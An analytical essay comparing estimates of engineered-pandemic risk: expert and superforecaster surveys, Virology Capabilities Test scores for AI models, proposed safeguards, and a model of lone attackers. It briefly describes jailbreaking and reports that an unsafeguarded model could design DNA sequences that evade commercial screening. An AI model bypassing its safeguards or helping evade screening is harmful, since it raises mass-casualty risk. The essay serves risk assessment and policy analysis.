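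Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave a somewhat higher figure, about a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic over the next hundred years. He defines this as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so his event is broader than the one in the 2008 survey. The figure is his own considered judgement, not the result of a model or a poll. It is also not fully independent of the earlier survey, since Ord worked at the Oxford institute that had organised the conference.

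Millett and Snyder-Beattie also tried to estimate the risk from past events. Deaths from terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons roughly follow a power law, in which attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. They assumed one attack a year, extended this pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, and guessed that one in ten of those would lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year, or about 0.01% by 2100, which is less than a hundredth of the 2008 survey's median.

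This calculation extrapolates from mostly small attacks to ones many orders of magnitude larger, and its last step is a guess. Millett and Snyder-Beattie regard it as conservative because it leaves out technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which they consider the main source of future risk. Someone who expects technology to change little can accept a figure near 0.01%, but there are no historical data for estimating the risk if it changes a great deal.

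### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether argument could narrow such gaps. From June to October 2022 it brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from several fields, including biosecurity. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, they considered another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded explanation, persuasion and updating as well as accuracy.

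At the end, the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01%, the same as the figure from the power law, while the biorisk experts' median was 1%. Their medians were much closer for smaller catastrophes. Dividing each group's median by its median for the next smaller event shows where their estimates diverge.

| Step, for an engineered pathogen by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Ratio |
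|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| If so, at least 10% of humanity dies | 20% | 29% | 1.5 |
| If so, fewer than 5,000 people survive | 1.25% | 33% | 27 |

The percentages in the last two rows are approximate because they combine medians from different questions, but most of the hundredfold gap comes from the last step. Once a pathogen has killed a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' medians imply about a 1 in 80 chance that it will kill nearly everyone, compared with 1 in 3 for the experts' medians.

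Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that to cause human extinction, a pathogen would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure. But disease has driven some animal species extinct, mostly amphibians. New diseases, often several at once, also killed most members of some Native American peoples after contact with Europeans. The worst loss Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite is 98%, among the Western Abenaki. They add that the most dangerous traits of existing diseases occur separately in nature, and that engineering might combine them.

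Even a loss as severe as the Abenaki's 98% would fall far short of the tournament's definition of extinction. It would leave 160 million of the world's eight billion people alive, 32,000 times the threshold of 5,000. To predict a fall to that level, a forecaster has to assume either a pathogen far worse than any on record or a collapse of society that kills most of the survivors. The experts' figure of 1 in 3 therefore needs more support than historical epidemics can give it. Those epidemics are also an imperfect guide for superforecasters who rely on them, because none was designed to kill as many people as possible.

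The experts in the tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters on some questions and less pessimistic on others. Williams reports that they predicted more uses of biological weapons with at least 1,000 deaths, but fewer with at least 100,000. It is hard to reconcile expecting fewer large attacks with thinking extinction a hundred times more likely. Part of the explanation may be that an engineered pathogen could also escape by accident. The experts may also have thought that a large attack, if one succeeded, would probably be extreme. Or the two medians may reflect different people's views, in which case they don't describe a coherent position.

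### Why debate did not produce agreement

Months of discussion changed few minds about extinction. The two groups disagreed about a step on which no evidence could arrive during the tournament, so participants had only each other's arguments to go on.

They also had different starting points. A forecaster who begins with the historical record needs a strong reason to move far from a very low estimate, while one who begins with what biotechnology may soon allow wants to know what would prevent a disaster. The two can agree on every fact about past epidemics and still disagree about the risk, because those facts don't determine which of them has the burden of proof.

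The rewards may have done little to help, because the prizes for predicting other participants' answers encouraged superforecasters to learn what the experts believed without giving them a reason to agree.

By 2025, enough of the short-range questions had resolved for the Forecasting Research Institute to score them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and participants who scored better did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-range risks. If one group had been clearly more accurate, its estimates of extinction risk would have deserved some extra weight.

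The scores showed that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Any part of their biological forecasts that depended on how fast AI would improve was therefore based on too slow a pace. It is unclear how much higher the forecasts would have been if both groups had expected faster progress, because nobody recorded how much of the biological risk each participant attributed to AI.

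### Who counts as an expert

Booker and colleagues quote two critics of the Lugar survey on why experts might overestimate risk. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued that the people most inclined to worry about threats to national security are the most likely to become experts in it. The journalist Carl Bialik added that a greater risk makes an expert's knowledge more valuable and can bring prominence and funding.

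Lugar's respondents fit this description. He chose people whose opinions he valued. Of the 84 who answered a question about government spending on non-proliferation, 66 said their country spent too little and none said it spent too much. But they may have held that opinion because they knew more about the danger than other people did. Selection and knowledge would lead to the same answers, so we cannot tell from the answers alone which explains them.

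The results of biological risk surveys depend to a large extent on who is invited. In the 2015 survey, the participants who knew most about biology were less worried than the rest, so an organiser could have lowered the average level of concern by inviting more biologists. Booker and colleagues estimated that the type of attack and the time period together accounted for only 8% of the variation in the answers to Lugar's survey. The rest presumably came in part from differences between respondents.

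Forecasts about nuclear weapons show the same gap between experts and superforecasters. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) reports a survey that asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters whether nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Haste probably does not explain the gap, since the median participant spent nine hours on this survey and a second one and wrote about 4,200 words. A sample of the American public gave 10%. Professional self-interest cannot explain why the public is more worried than the experts, and the superforecasters are the unusual group in this comparison.

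The way superforecasters are selected may bias their estimates of extinction risk downward. They are chosen for their accuracy on short-run questions, and on many of these the safest answer is that nothing dramatic will happen. Someone who always underestimated the probability of catastrophes by a factor of a hundred would still score well in ordinary years. Superforecasters' track records are therefore weak evidence for their extinction estimates, although those estimates may well be right.

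Biorisk experts were only a small part of the tournament's 80 experts. Inviting a few different people could have moved the biorisk group's median noticeably, so the difference between 1% and, say, 0.5% means little. Lowering the median to 0.01% would take a much larger change in the group's membership.

### When a decision needs one number

Comparing estimates for different events makes the spread look wider than it is. The superforecasters' median for extinction from a natural pathogen was 0.0018%, or about 1 in 56,000. The experts' 1 in 100 for an engineered pathogen is more than 500 times as high. For engineered pathogens alone, the estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a 100-fold difference. Adding each group's estimate for natural pathogens gives 0.0118% and 1.01%, a ratio of about 86.

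A hundredfold gap is still too wide for an average to be very informative. The arithmetic mean of the superforecasters' 0.01% and the experts' 1% is about 0.5%, which is half the experts' median and fifty times the superforecasters'. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.1%. The choice between the two changes the result fivefold and depends on how one thinks disagreement should be treated.

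Someone who has to choose can instead weight each group's forecast by how likely she thinks that group is to be right. If she gives the experts a 10% chance and the superforecasters 90%, her estimate is 0.109%, of which 0.1 percentage points come from the experts. Her estimate would fall to 0.02% only if she lowered the experts' chance to about 1%. The low forecast has little effect on the weighted average, which depends almost entirely on how likely she thinks the high one is to be right.

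Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would reduce the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen by one hundredth of its current level. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the project would save 800,000 lives in expectation on the experts' figure, at $125 each, and 8,000 lives on the superforecasters' figure, at $12,500 each. A funder willing to pay $50,000 per life would support the project on either figure, but a funder with a limit of $5,000 would support it only on the experts' figure.

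The estimates can also favour different kinds of work. The superforecasters' medians imply about 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive from extinction, and at least 6.3 million from catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone. The experts' medians imply 80 million and at least 16 million respectively. A planner who trusts the superforecasters and counts only people now alive should therefore care mostly about severe pandemics that most people would survive. One who trusts the experts should put protection against the very worst pathogens first, unless she thinks a typical lesser catastrophe would kill half of humanity or more. Counting future generations would make extinction more important on either estimate.

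## The 2025 survey on language models and safeguards

In their 2025 survey, Williams and colleagues asked directly about AI's contribution to biological risk, which the 2022 tournament had not separated from that of other sources. They described hypothetical AI advances, such as a very high score on a virology test, and asked how each would change the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

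### The panel and its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. It looked for experts among the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Of the 46 experts who took part, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and eight in laboratory biology only. The other 22 participants were superforecasters.

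The panel included many more people with laboratory experience than a typical security survey does. This may have lowered the panel's estimates, as biologists' answers did in the 2015 Delphi survey, but recruiting at workshops on AI and biosecurity may have raised them.

Participants considered thirteen scenarios about what LLMs could do. Each scenario assumed that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had found a particular capability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. That date was about a year after the survey and left almost two years for someone to misuse the capability before 2028.

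| Assumption | Median expert forecast for 2028 | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.3 |

The influenza scenario has a lower median than the test scenario, which is odd because a world in which half of all untrained people could make a live virus sounds far more dangerous than one in which AI does well on a test. Respondents may have reasoned that influenza is a single virus to which many people have some immunity, while the test covers virology in general. They may also have thought that an AI system with a top score would help skilled attackers as well as novices.

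Respondents may instead have had a general sense that much better AI would make the risk four or five times as high, and given roughly that answer for every scenario. Their estimates rose by similar amounts for several other capabilities, which fits this explanation. If so, the survey is good evidence that experts worry about capable AI in biology, but it is little help in deciding which test result should worry them most.

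### How precise the medians are

Williams and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the experts' medians. These intervals show how far a median might move if the organisers had drawn a different sample from the same population. With 46 answers ranked by size, the interval runs from roughly the 16th answer to the 31st. With 22 answers, it runs from about the 6th to the 17th, which is more than half of them.

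The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', but with only 22 superforecasters, the survey could easily have missed a large difference. If their answers varied as widely as those in the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the confidence interval for their median would run from nearly 0.005% to nearly 1%. Confidence intervals also assume a random sample, but the organisers chose participants deliberately.

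The wide gap that Williams reported between the two groups in the 2022 tournament was about human extinction. They had roughly agreed on smaller catastrophes, and an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is nearer to those, so the similarity in the 2025 survey does not mean that they have come to agree since.

The increase from one forecast to the other is probably more reliable than either forecast alone. Each respondent gave both numbers, so someone whose answers are always ten times too high can still be right about the ratio between them. But the fivefold increase is between two group medians, and individual respondents' increases may be quite different. Suppose three people give baselines of 0.01%, 0.3% and 3%. Under the condition, the first raises her forecast to 1.5% and the other two leave theirs unchanged. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, although no individual forecast does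 and two of the three people think the condition makes no difference.

The form of the questions may also have raised the estimates. Respondents asked in one scenario after another how a new AI capability would change the risk may feel that they shouldn't answer "not at all". When the initial probability is very small, even a modest increase can multiply it many times over.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

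The condition that attracted the most attention refers to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Laboratory work often fails for reasons that written protocols do not mention, and a researcher who gets stuck usually shows the result to a more experienced colleague. The VCT is meant to measure how well an AI system can take that colleague's place.

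To build the test described in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio collected more than 500 questions from 68 virologists, who drew on their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out some material it judged too hazardous. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image.

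To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the same questions.

The specialists' low scores mean that they often disagreed with the answer key, which consists of answers that a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that the models do well because they learned from text by a great many specialists and can therefore reproduce the consensus better than any one of them. A high score may thus partly reflect agreement with the field's prevailing opinion. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI systems consistently disagreed with the answer key, so the key may sometimes be wrong.

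Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it outperformed every virologist who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for OpenAI's next model, released in June 2026.

| | VCT score | Share of virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|
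| Average virologist, on questions in own specialty | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (tested by April 2025) | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 (tested by April 2025) | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | 100% |

A score of 54% leaves plenty of room for improvement, which is unusual for a test of this kind. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI systems had approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests related to biological risk, though the VCT was an exception. But comparing models with human experts is no longer informative once a model outperforms all of them. Further gains show that models are getting better at the test, but not whether they would be more useful to someone working in a laboratory.

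SecureBio cautions that a high score does not measure danger, because the test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day. Users also have to get as far as a failed experiment before they can ask for this kind of help. SecureBio replies that tutorials and chatbots can take a beginner to that point, and that the test covers the problems on which people are most likely to fail without an experienced adviser. This is plausible, but a set of questions cannot show whether beginners can carry out good advice.

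### A milestone that came years early

Participants in the 2025 survey also forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Most did not expect this until after 2030, and they thought most of the capabilities in the survey were likely to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio to test real teams and found that o3 already matched the best one by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. By then, AI systems had probably also reached another threshold in the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

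Lack of information partly explains how forecasts could be wrong by five years or more about something only months away. SecureBio had not yet published any results. The first model to beat the median individual virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had come out in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. SecureBio's own researchers were surprised to discover this.

The study of teams took place after the survey, so participants also did not know what score a top team would get. A respondent who imagined virologists answering most of the questions correctly was forecasting when AI would do the same, and even GPT-5.6 Sol gets only a little over half of them right. Respondents may have overestimated human experts as well as underestimating AI.

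These two mistakes affect the risk forecasts differently. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of AI progress set her 2028 baseline too low by her own reasoning, and she should raise it. A forecaster who overestimated the virologists has less reason to change her baseline, because she gave her 1.5% estimate for a more impressive achievement than the one that took place.

### Whether the 1.5% applies now

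TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The reasoning is that experts said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team, and AI has matched one, so experts should now put the risk at 1.5%.

This argument works for a single consistent forecaster who learns nothing else. If she gave the condition a 5% chance of being met by early 2026, her baseline of 0.3% was a weighted average of a 1.5% risk if it was met and a risk of about 0.24% if it was not. The condition has now been met, so only the 1.5% applies.

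TIME wrote that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. This misreads the baseline, which was a forecast for 2028, not an estimate of the risk in 2024.

The main difficulty is that forecasters infer more than the fact that AI has met the condition. A respondent who expected this in the 2030s had to imagine much faster progress for it to happen by early 2026, probably on more than one test. Her 1.5% may be a forecast for a world in which AI systems can also guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

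An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a respondent thinks the annual risk is 2% if AI gives novices substantial practical help in the laboratory and 0.25% if it doesn't. She also thinks that an AI system able to match top virologists on the VCT would have a 70% chance of giving that help. Her conditional forecast is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 0.25% ≈ 1.5%

If she then sees evidence that lowers the 70% to 20%, her forecast becomes

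0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 0.6%

A forecaster who estimated the risk at 1.5% if AI met a certain condition can consistently give a different estimate now that AI has met it, provided she has learned something else relevant in the meantime. Some evidence that could change her estimate exists. For example, a laboratory trial in mid-2025 found that LLMs gave novices no significant benefit.

The survey connected with that trial also gives some indication of how forecasters interpreted the test result. Parry and colleagues began collecting forecasts from their 77 respondents in August 2025 at the earliest, months after SecureBio had published o3's score. The median forecast was still 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. The panel had a different mix of people, and some may not have heard about the score. Even so, if specialists had generally concluded that the risk was now 1.5%, the median should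 have been well above 0.3%.

Newer models are a reason to raise the estimate again. The trial tested systems from mid-2025, while the survey's scenarios concerned early 2026. By April 2026, two models had outperformed every virologist SecureBio tested. Forecasters who had expected such results in the 2030s should also have raised their expectations for 2028. An estimate somewhat above 0.3% therefore seems reasonable, but quoting 1.5% as the experts' current view goes beyond what they said.

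The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted. If they now answer close to 1.5%, their conditional forecasts were a good guide to how they would react. If they answer close to 0.3%, those forecasts deserve less trust, and so do other surveys that ask people how they would respond to a future test result.

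### The forecast effect of safeguards

The questions about safeguards started from the influenza scenario. Participants assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and then forecast the risk with various measures in place.

Some of the measures apply to AI models. Governments would require the most advanced models to be proprietary, so that outsiders could not download and modify them. Developers would also have to protect them against jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Under other measures, major economies would require companies that make custom DNA and RNA to check who their customers are and screen for suspicious orders.

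With both kinds of safeguard in place, the median expert's forecast in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI had added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the safeguards removed 0.85 points, or almost 90% of that increase. The forecast also returned close to the baseline in the 10% scenario.

An effect of this size is believable if the measures work at different stages. Someone who gets past a model's restrictions still has to obtain the genetic material, and someone who could obtain it may lack the instructions. If each kind of measure independently stopped two thirds of the added risk, one ninth of it would remain, or about 0.1 percentage points. The total risk would then be 0.4%, the same as the experts' median.

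The measures may not be independent in practice, however. SecureBio tested whether a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards could design genetic sequences that pass commercial screening. It succeeded in the large majority of attempts, though by a known method that would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. The version with safeguards refused the task. An attacker who gets around a model's safeguards may therefore also get help evading the screening, so the two protections could fail together.

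The forecast also assumes that governments and companies adopt the whole package. TIME reported in 2025 that no law required DNA companies to screen the sequences they receive. AI models also differ in how often they refuse high-risk biological prompts. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, refused 66% of them, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. The requirement that advanced models stay proprietary is especially fragile, because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has released a model for anyone to download.

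The 0.4% is also a conditional forecast, so it has the same weakness as the 1.5%. If major economies all pass laws on DNA screening, their governments probably take biological risk seriously in other ways, for example by detecting outbreaks earlier and preparing vaccines. Respondents may have taken this into account. If so, the fall from 1.5% to 0.4% overstates what the listed measures would achieve by themselves.

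The absolute benefit of safeguards depends on how much risk AI adds. For an event that kills 100,000 people, the survey's minimum, cutting the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points prevents 850 expected deaths a year. If AI has raised the risk only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and the same safeguards remove the same share of the increase, they prevent about 270. They could still be well worth having, but a decision-maker who uses the survey to justify their cost needs to judge how much AI has raised the risk.

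### A much higher figure for AI-enabled weapons

In a 2026 survey by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers reportedly gave a 12% probability of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons by 2030. This is forty times the 0.3% baseline in the 2025 survey, but the two figures cover different periods and events.

Much of the gap comes from the length of the forecast period. If the forecast covers the five years from 2026 to 2030 and the risk is the same in each, 12% overall is about 2.5% a year, which is roughly eight times the baseline but less than twice the conditional forecast of 1.5%. The conditional forecast is arguably the better comparison, since anyone answering in 2026 could have known that AI had already outperformed virologists on the VCT.

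Differences in wording can account for the rest. Biological weapons are only one kind of weapon that AI might improve, and harm may count as catastrophic without an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. If a respondent thought that a fifth of the danger from AI-enabled weapons was biological, her estimate of 2.5% a year would include a biological risk of about 0.5%, close to the 2025 baseline. The 2025 survey counts accidents as well as attacks, including a laboratory leak in which AI played no part. Neither event includes all of the other, so a consistent respondent could give either one the higher probability.

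The choice of respondents may have widened the gap further. The 2025 survey selected people for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity or for their forecasting record, whereas a survey about AI-enabled weapons in general needs a wider range of expertise. Separating the effect of the panel from that of the wording would require asking the same people both questions.

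## A model of attacks by lone individuals

Righetti's model treats the attackers' skill, their motives and the virus they would use as separate factors. A survey respondent gives a single probability, so readers can't tell how much each factor contributed to it. Righetti built the model to turn the results of AI companies' biological tests into estimates of risk. For example, it is meant to estimate how much more likely an epidemic would become if a trial found that an AI system enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus.

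The attackers in the model are one to five people who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. This definition would include Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber, but not Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons. An attack counts only if the attackers make a contagious virus and the epidemic kills more than 10,000 people.

### Six inputs and the evidence for them

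Righetti divides potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and others. He counts only those who could afford the equipment. For each group, he multiplies five numbers to get the annual probability of an epidemic, then multiplies the result by a sixth to get expected deaths.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
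|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

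The number of people is one of the most certain inputs. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant doctorate in the United States. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include earlier year groups. Roughly 45 year groups are of working age, but the older ones were smaller and learned other techniques. He then multiplies by 0.6 for the share with enough money and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gives about 87,000. He rounds this to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

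The chance of success in the laboratory is much harder to estimate. Righetti knew of no public study that had measured how well novices do such work, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside her own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online courses. He cites Rose and colleagues (2024), whose twelve experts put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals. Answers to the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues imply a chance of about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs.

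The number of successful attackers depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates from studies of past plots and the survey answers that about half of the remaining attackers give up each time the duration of the effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, 32% would go on to three months, 16% to six and 8% to a year. The survey's median answers imply that 63% of the graduates who succeed would have kept going for at least a year. An AI system would therefore add many more successful attackers only if it helped people who would otherwise quit within a few months.

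Operational success covers everything outside the laboratory, such as getting materials and avoiding arrest. The summary table in Righetti's paper mislabels it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which would mean that two thirds of capable PhDs fail. It is a success rate in his detailed tables, where he multiplies the 33,000 PhDs who could make a virus in a laboratory by 65% to get the 22,000 who could also carry out an attack. Taking the label literally barely changes the total risk, from 0.16% to 0.18% a year, but wrongly attributes half of it to science graduates and only a third to PhDs.

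Righetti has no direct data on the operational problem, so he compares it with other difficult crimes. In one database, 10 of 48 individuals (21%) who sought biological agents obtained them. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. He sets his estimates of success somewhat above 21%, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable. His text and tables give different figures for the two less expert groups (26%, 33% and 50%). The calculations here use 26%, the figure in his main results.

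Righetti says little about the chance that a release causes an epidemic, because the details could help an attacker. He assumes a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that the virus spreads widely. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%.

The death toll comes from the record of natural epidemics. Most of the averages he considered lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but much of that comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Excluding such epidemics lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Experts in the 2025 survey thought human-caused epidemics of that size were much less likely than the natural record would suggest.

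### The calculation for each group

In the model without AI, about 20,000 biology PhDs are able to carry out an attack (150,000 × 20% × 67%). At 0.3 attempts per million people, the chance that one of them releases a virus in a given year is 0.6%. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic from this group is 0.12%.

Righetti then assumes that AI systems have passed two tests and that nobody has put new safeguards in place. The first test is a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%. In the second, a panel of security specialists scores attack plans that graduates write with AI, and the average is seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

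He represents this scenario by raising the laboratory success rate to 40% for PhDs, 11% for science graduates and 1% for others. He also doubles the attempt rate for graduates and others, since more people might try if they thought they could succeed.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able to carry out an attack, before | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,000 |
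| Annual epidemic risk, before | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Able to carry out an attack, after | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1.13 million |
| Annual epidemic risk, after | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.14% |

Biology PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the risk before the AI capabilities arrive. Afterwards, science graduates account for 60% of the risk and PhDs for 21%. Closer supervision of professional biologists would therefore address most of the baseline risk but only about a fifth of the later risk. The number of capable people rises ninefold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because nearly all of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to attempt an attack.

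### Simulated results and their ranges

Righetti's published results come from a computer simulation. It draws a random value for each input from the range he considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual epidemic risk | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

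The figures in brackets are 90% ranges. The difference of 12,000 deaths a year comes to about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life, a value Righetti bases on US government guidance. He gives lower figures in a web abstract for GovAI, the research organisation that published the model, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and about 10,000 expected deaths.

The simulated risks are close to those calculated by hand, but other results differ. The simulated number of capable people before AI is 89,000, compared with 124,000 by hand. Multiplying a 0.16% risk by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 expected deaths, twice the simulated figure.

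One reason is that some of the single figures in Righetti's tables are means and others are medians. He thinks the death toll lies between 100,000 and 10 million. If it follows a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve he uses for most inputs, its median is about 1 million and its mean is close to his single figure of 2.5 million.

Medians also can't simply be added. Suppose that three quantities each have a two in three chance of being 1 and a one in three chance of being 10. The median of each is 1, but the median of their sum is 12 rather than 3, because at least one will usually be 10. Similarly, the simulated median chances of an attack are 0.35% a year for PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for others. These add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three groups together is about 1%.

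The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths" a year appear to be medians, though the term normally means an average. If the simulated values are roughly lognormal, the averages are about four times as high, around 8,000 and nearly 60,000 deaths a year. Comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save requires the averages.

Compounding the average annual risk of 1.14% overstates the risk over several decades, because the 40% chance that some known virus design could cause an epidemic is uncertainty about a fact that does not change from one attack to the next. After the AI capabilities arrive, the annual risk from known viruses is 2.8% if some design would work and zero if none would. Over fifty years, compounding the average gives a 44% chance of at least one epidemic, whereas calculating the risk separately for each case and weighting the results by their probabilities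 gives about 31%.

### How much of the increase comes from the trial

The assumed trial measures how often science graduates succeed in the laboratory. If that input alone rises from 1% to 11%, the total risk rises from 0.16% to 0.47%, about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that such a result would imply that AI also doubles the success rate of PhDs, multiplies that of less educated people by ten, and persuades more people to try. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial would not measure any of them.

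Righetti's assumptions about skill at planning attacks don't change any of the model's inputs. He expects AI to help with operational problems, but he also expects the graduates who complete the laboratory stage with AI's help to be less capable than the few who complete it without AI. He assumes that these two effects cancel out.

His treatment of the trial may overstate how much AI would help attackers. Participants would have three months, $100,000 and a payment for success, so most would presumably keep going, but he estimates that only about a third of real attackers would last that long. A gain of 10 percentage points among people who persist for three months is therefore closer to 3 points among everyone who starts, unless AI also keeps people going or helps the most persistent far more. With a gain of 3 points for science graduates and his other assumptions unchanged, the risk would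 rise to about 0.7% a year.

Righetti's trial would also have only 100 participants, which is small for the effect it is meant to detect. If half of them had the newest AI systems, success rates of 1% and 11% would typically mean zero or one success in one group and five or six in the other. A difference of six to one would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, which is presumably why he adds that a second team should be able to replicate the finding.

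### How many people would try

The model defines an attempt as at least a month of effort, within a year, towards making a virus as a weapon. Nobody knows how often this happens. For both PhDs and science graduates, Righetti's 90% range runs from a tenth of his central estimate to ten times it. Risk is proportional to the attempt rate, so a tenfold change in the rate changes the risk tenfold.

| Attempt rate in all groups | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
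|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the central estimate | 0.016% | 0.11% |
| Central estimate | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Ten times the central estimate | 1.6% | 11% |

The AI capabilities multiply the risk by seven, while the highest plausible attempt rate is a hundred times the lowest. If the lowest rate is right, the risk with AI is smaller than the central estimate of the risk without AI. The sevenfold increase is more reliable than either percentage, because an error that affects every group equally cancels out of the ratio. Errors in one group's rate relative to another's could still change it.

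Righetti estimated the rate for science graduates from comparable behaviour. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins, and at least half of the perpetrators whose education is known had a degree. Over thirty years and some 21 million graduates, this works out to about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. His colleague Rose Hadshar judged from case studies that two or three graduates since 1970 would have pursued an epidemic weapon if the technology had been available, which implies about 0.002 per million per year.

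He also compares such attempts with plots to kill American presidents, but his figures conflict. In his appendix, he counts 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults, and correctly derives one plot per 400 million people per year, or 0.0025 per million. In the main text, he gives 32 plots per 400 million, which he rounds to 0.1 per million. This looks like a slip, since 175 million adults account for 400 million person-years in only a little over two years.

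The central estimate of 0.03 lies between 0.01 and the mistaken 0.1, but is well above the other three figures. It implies that science graduates make 0.6 attempts a year worldwide, or 18 in thirty years. The appendix's final estimate for the average person is one attempt per billion people per year, a thirtieth of the main table's rate for graduates.

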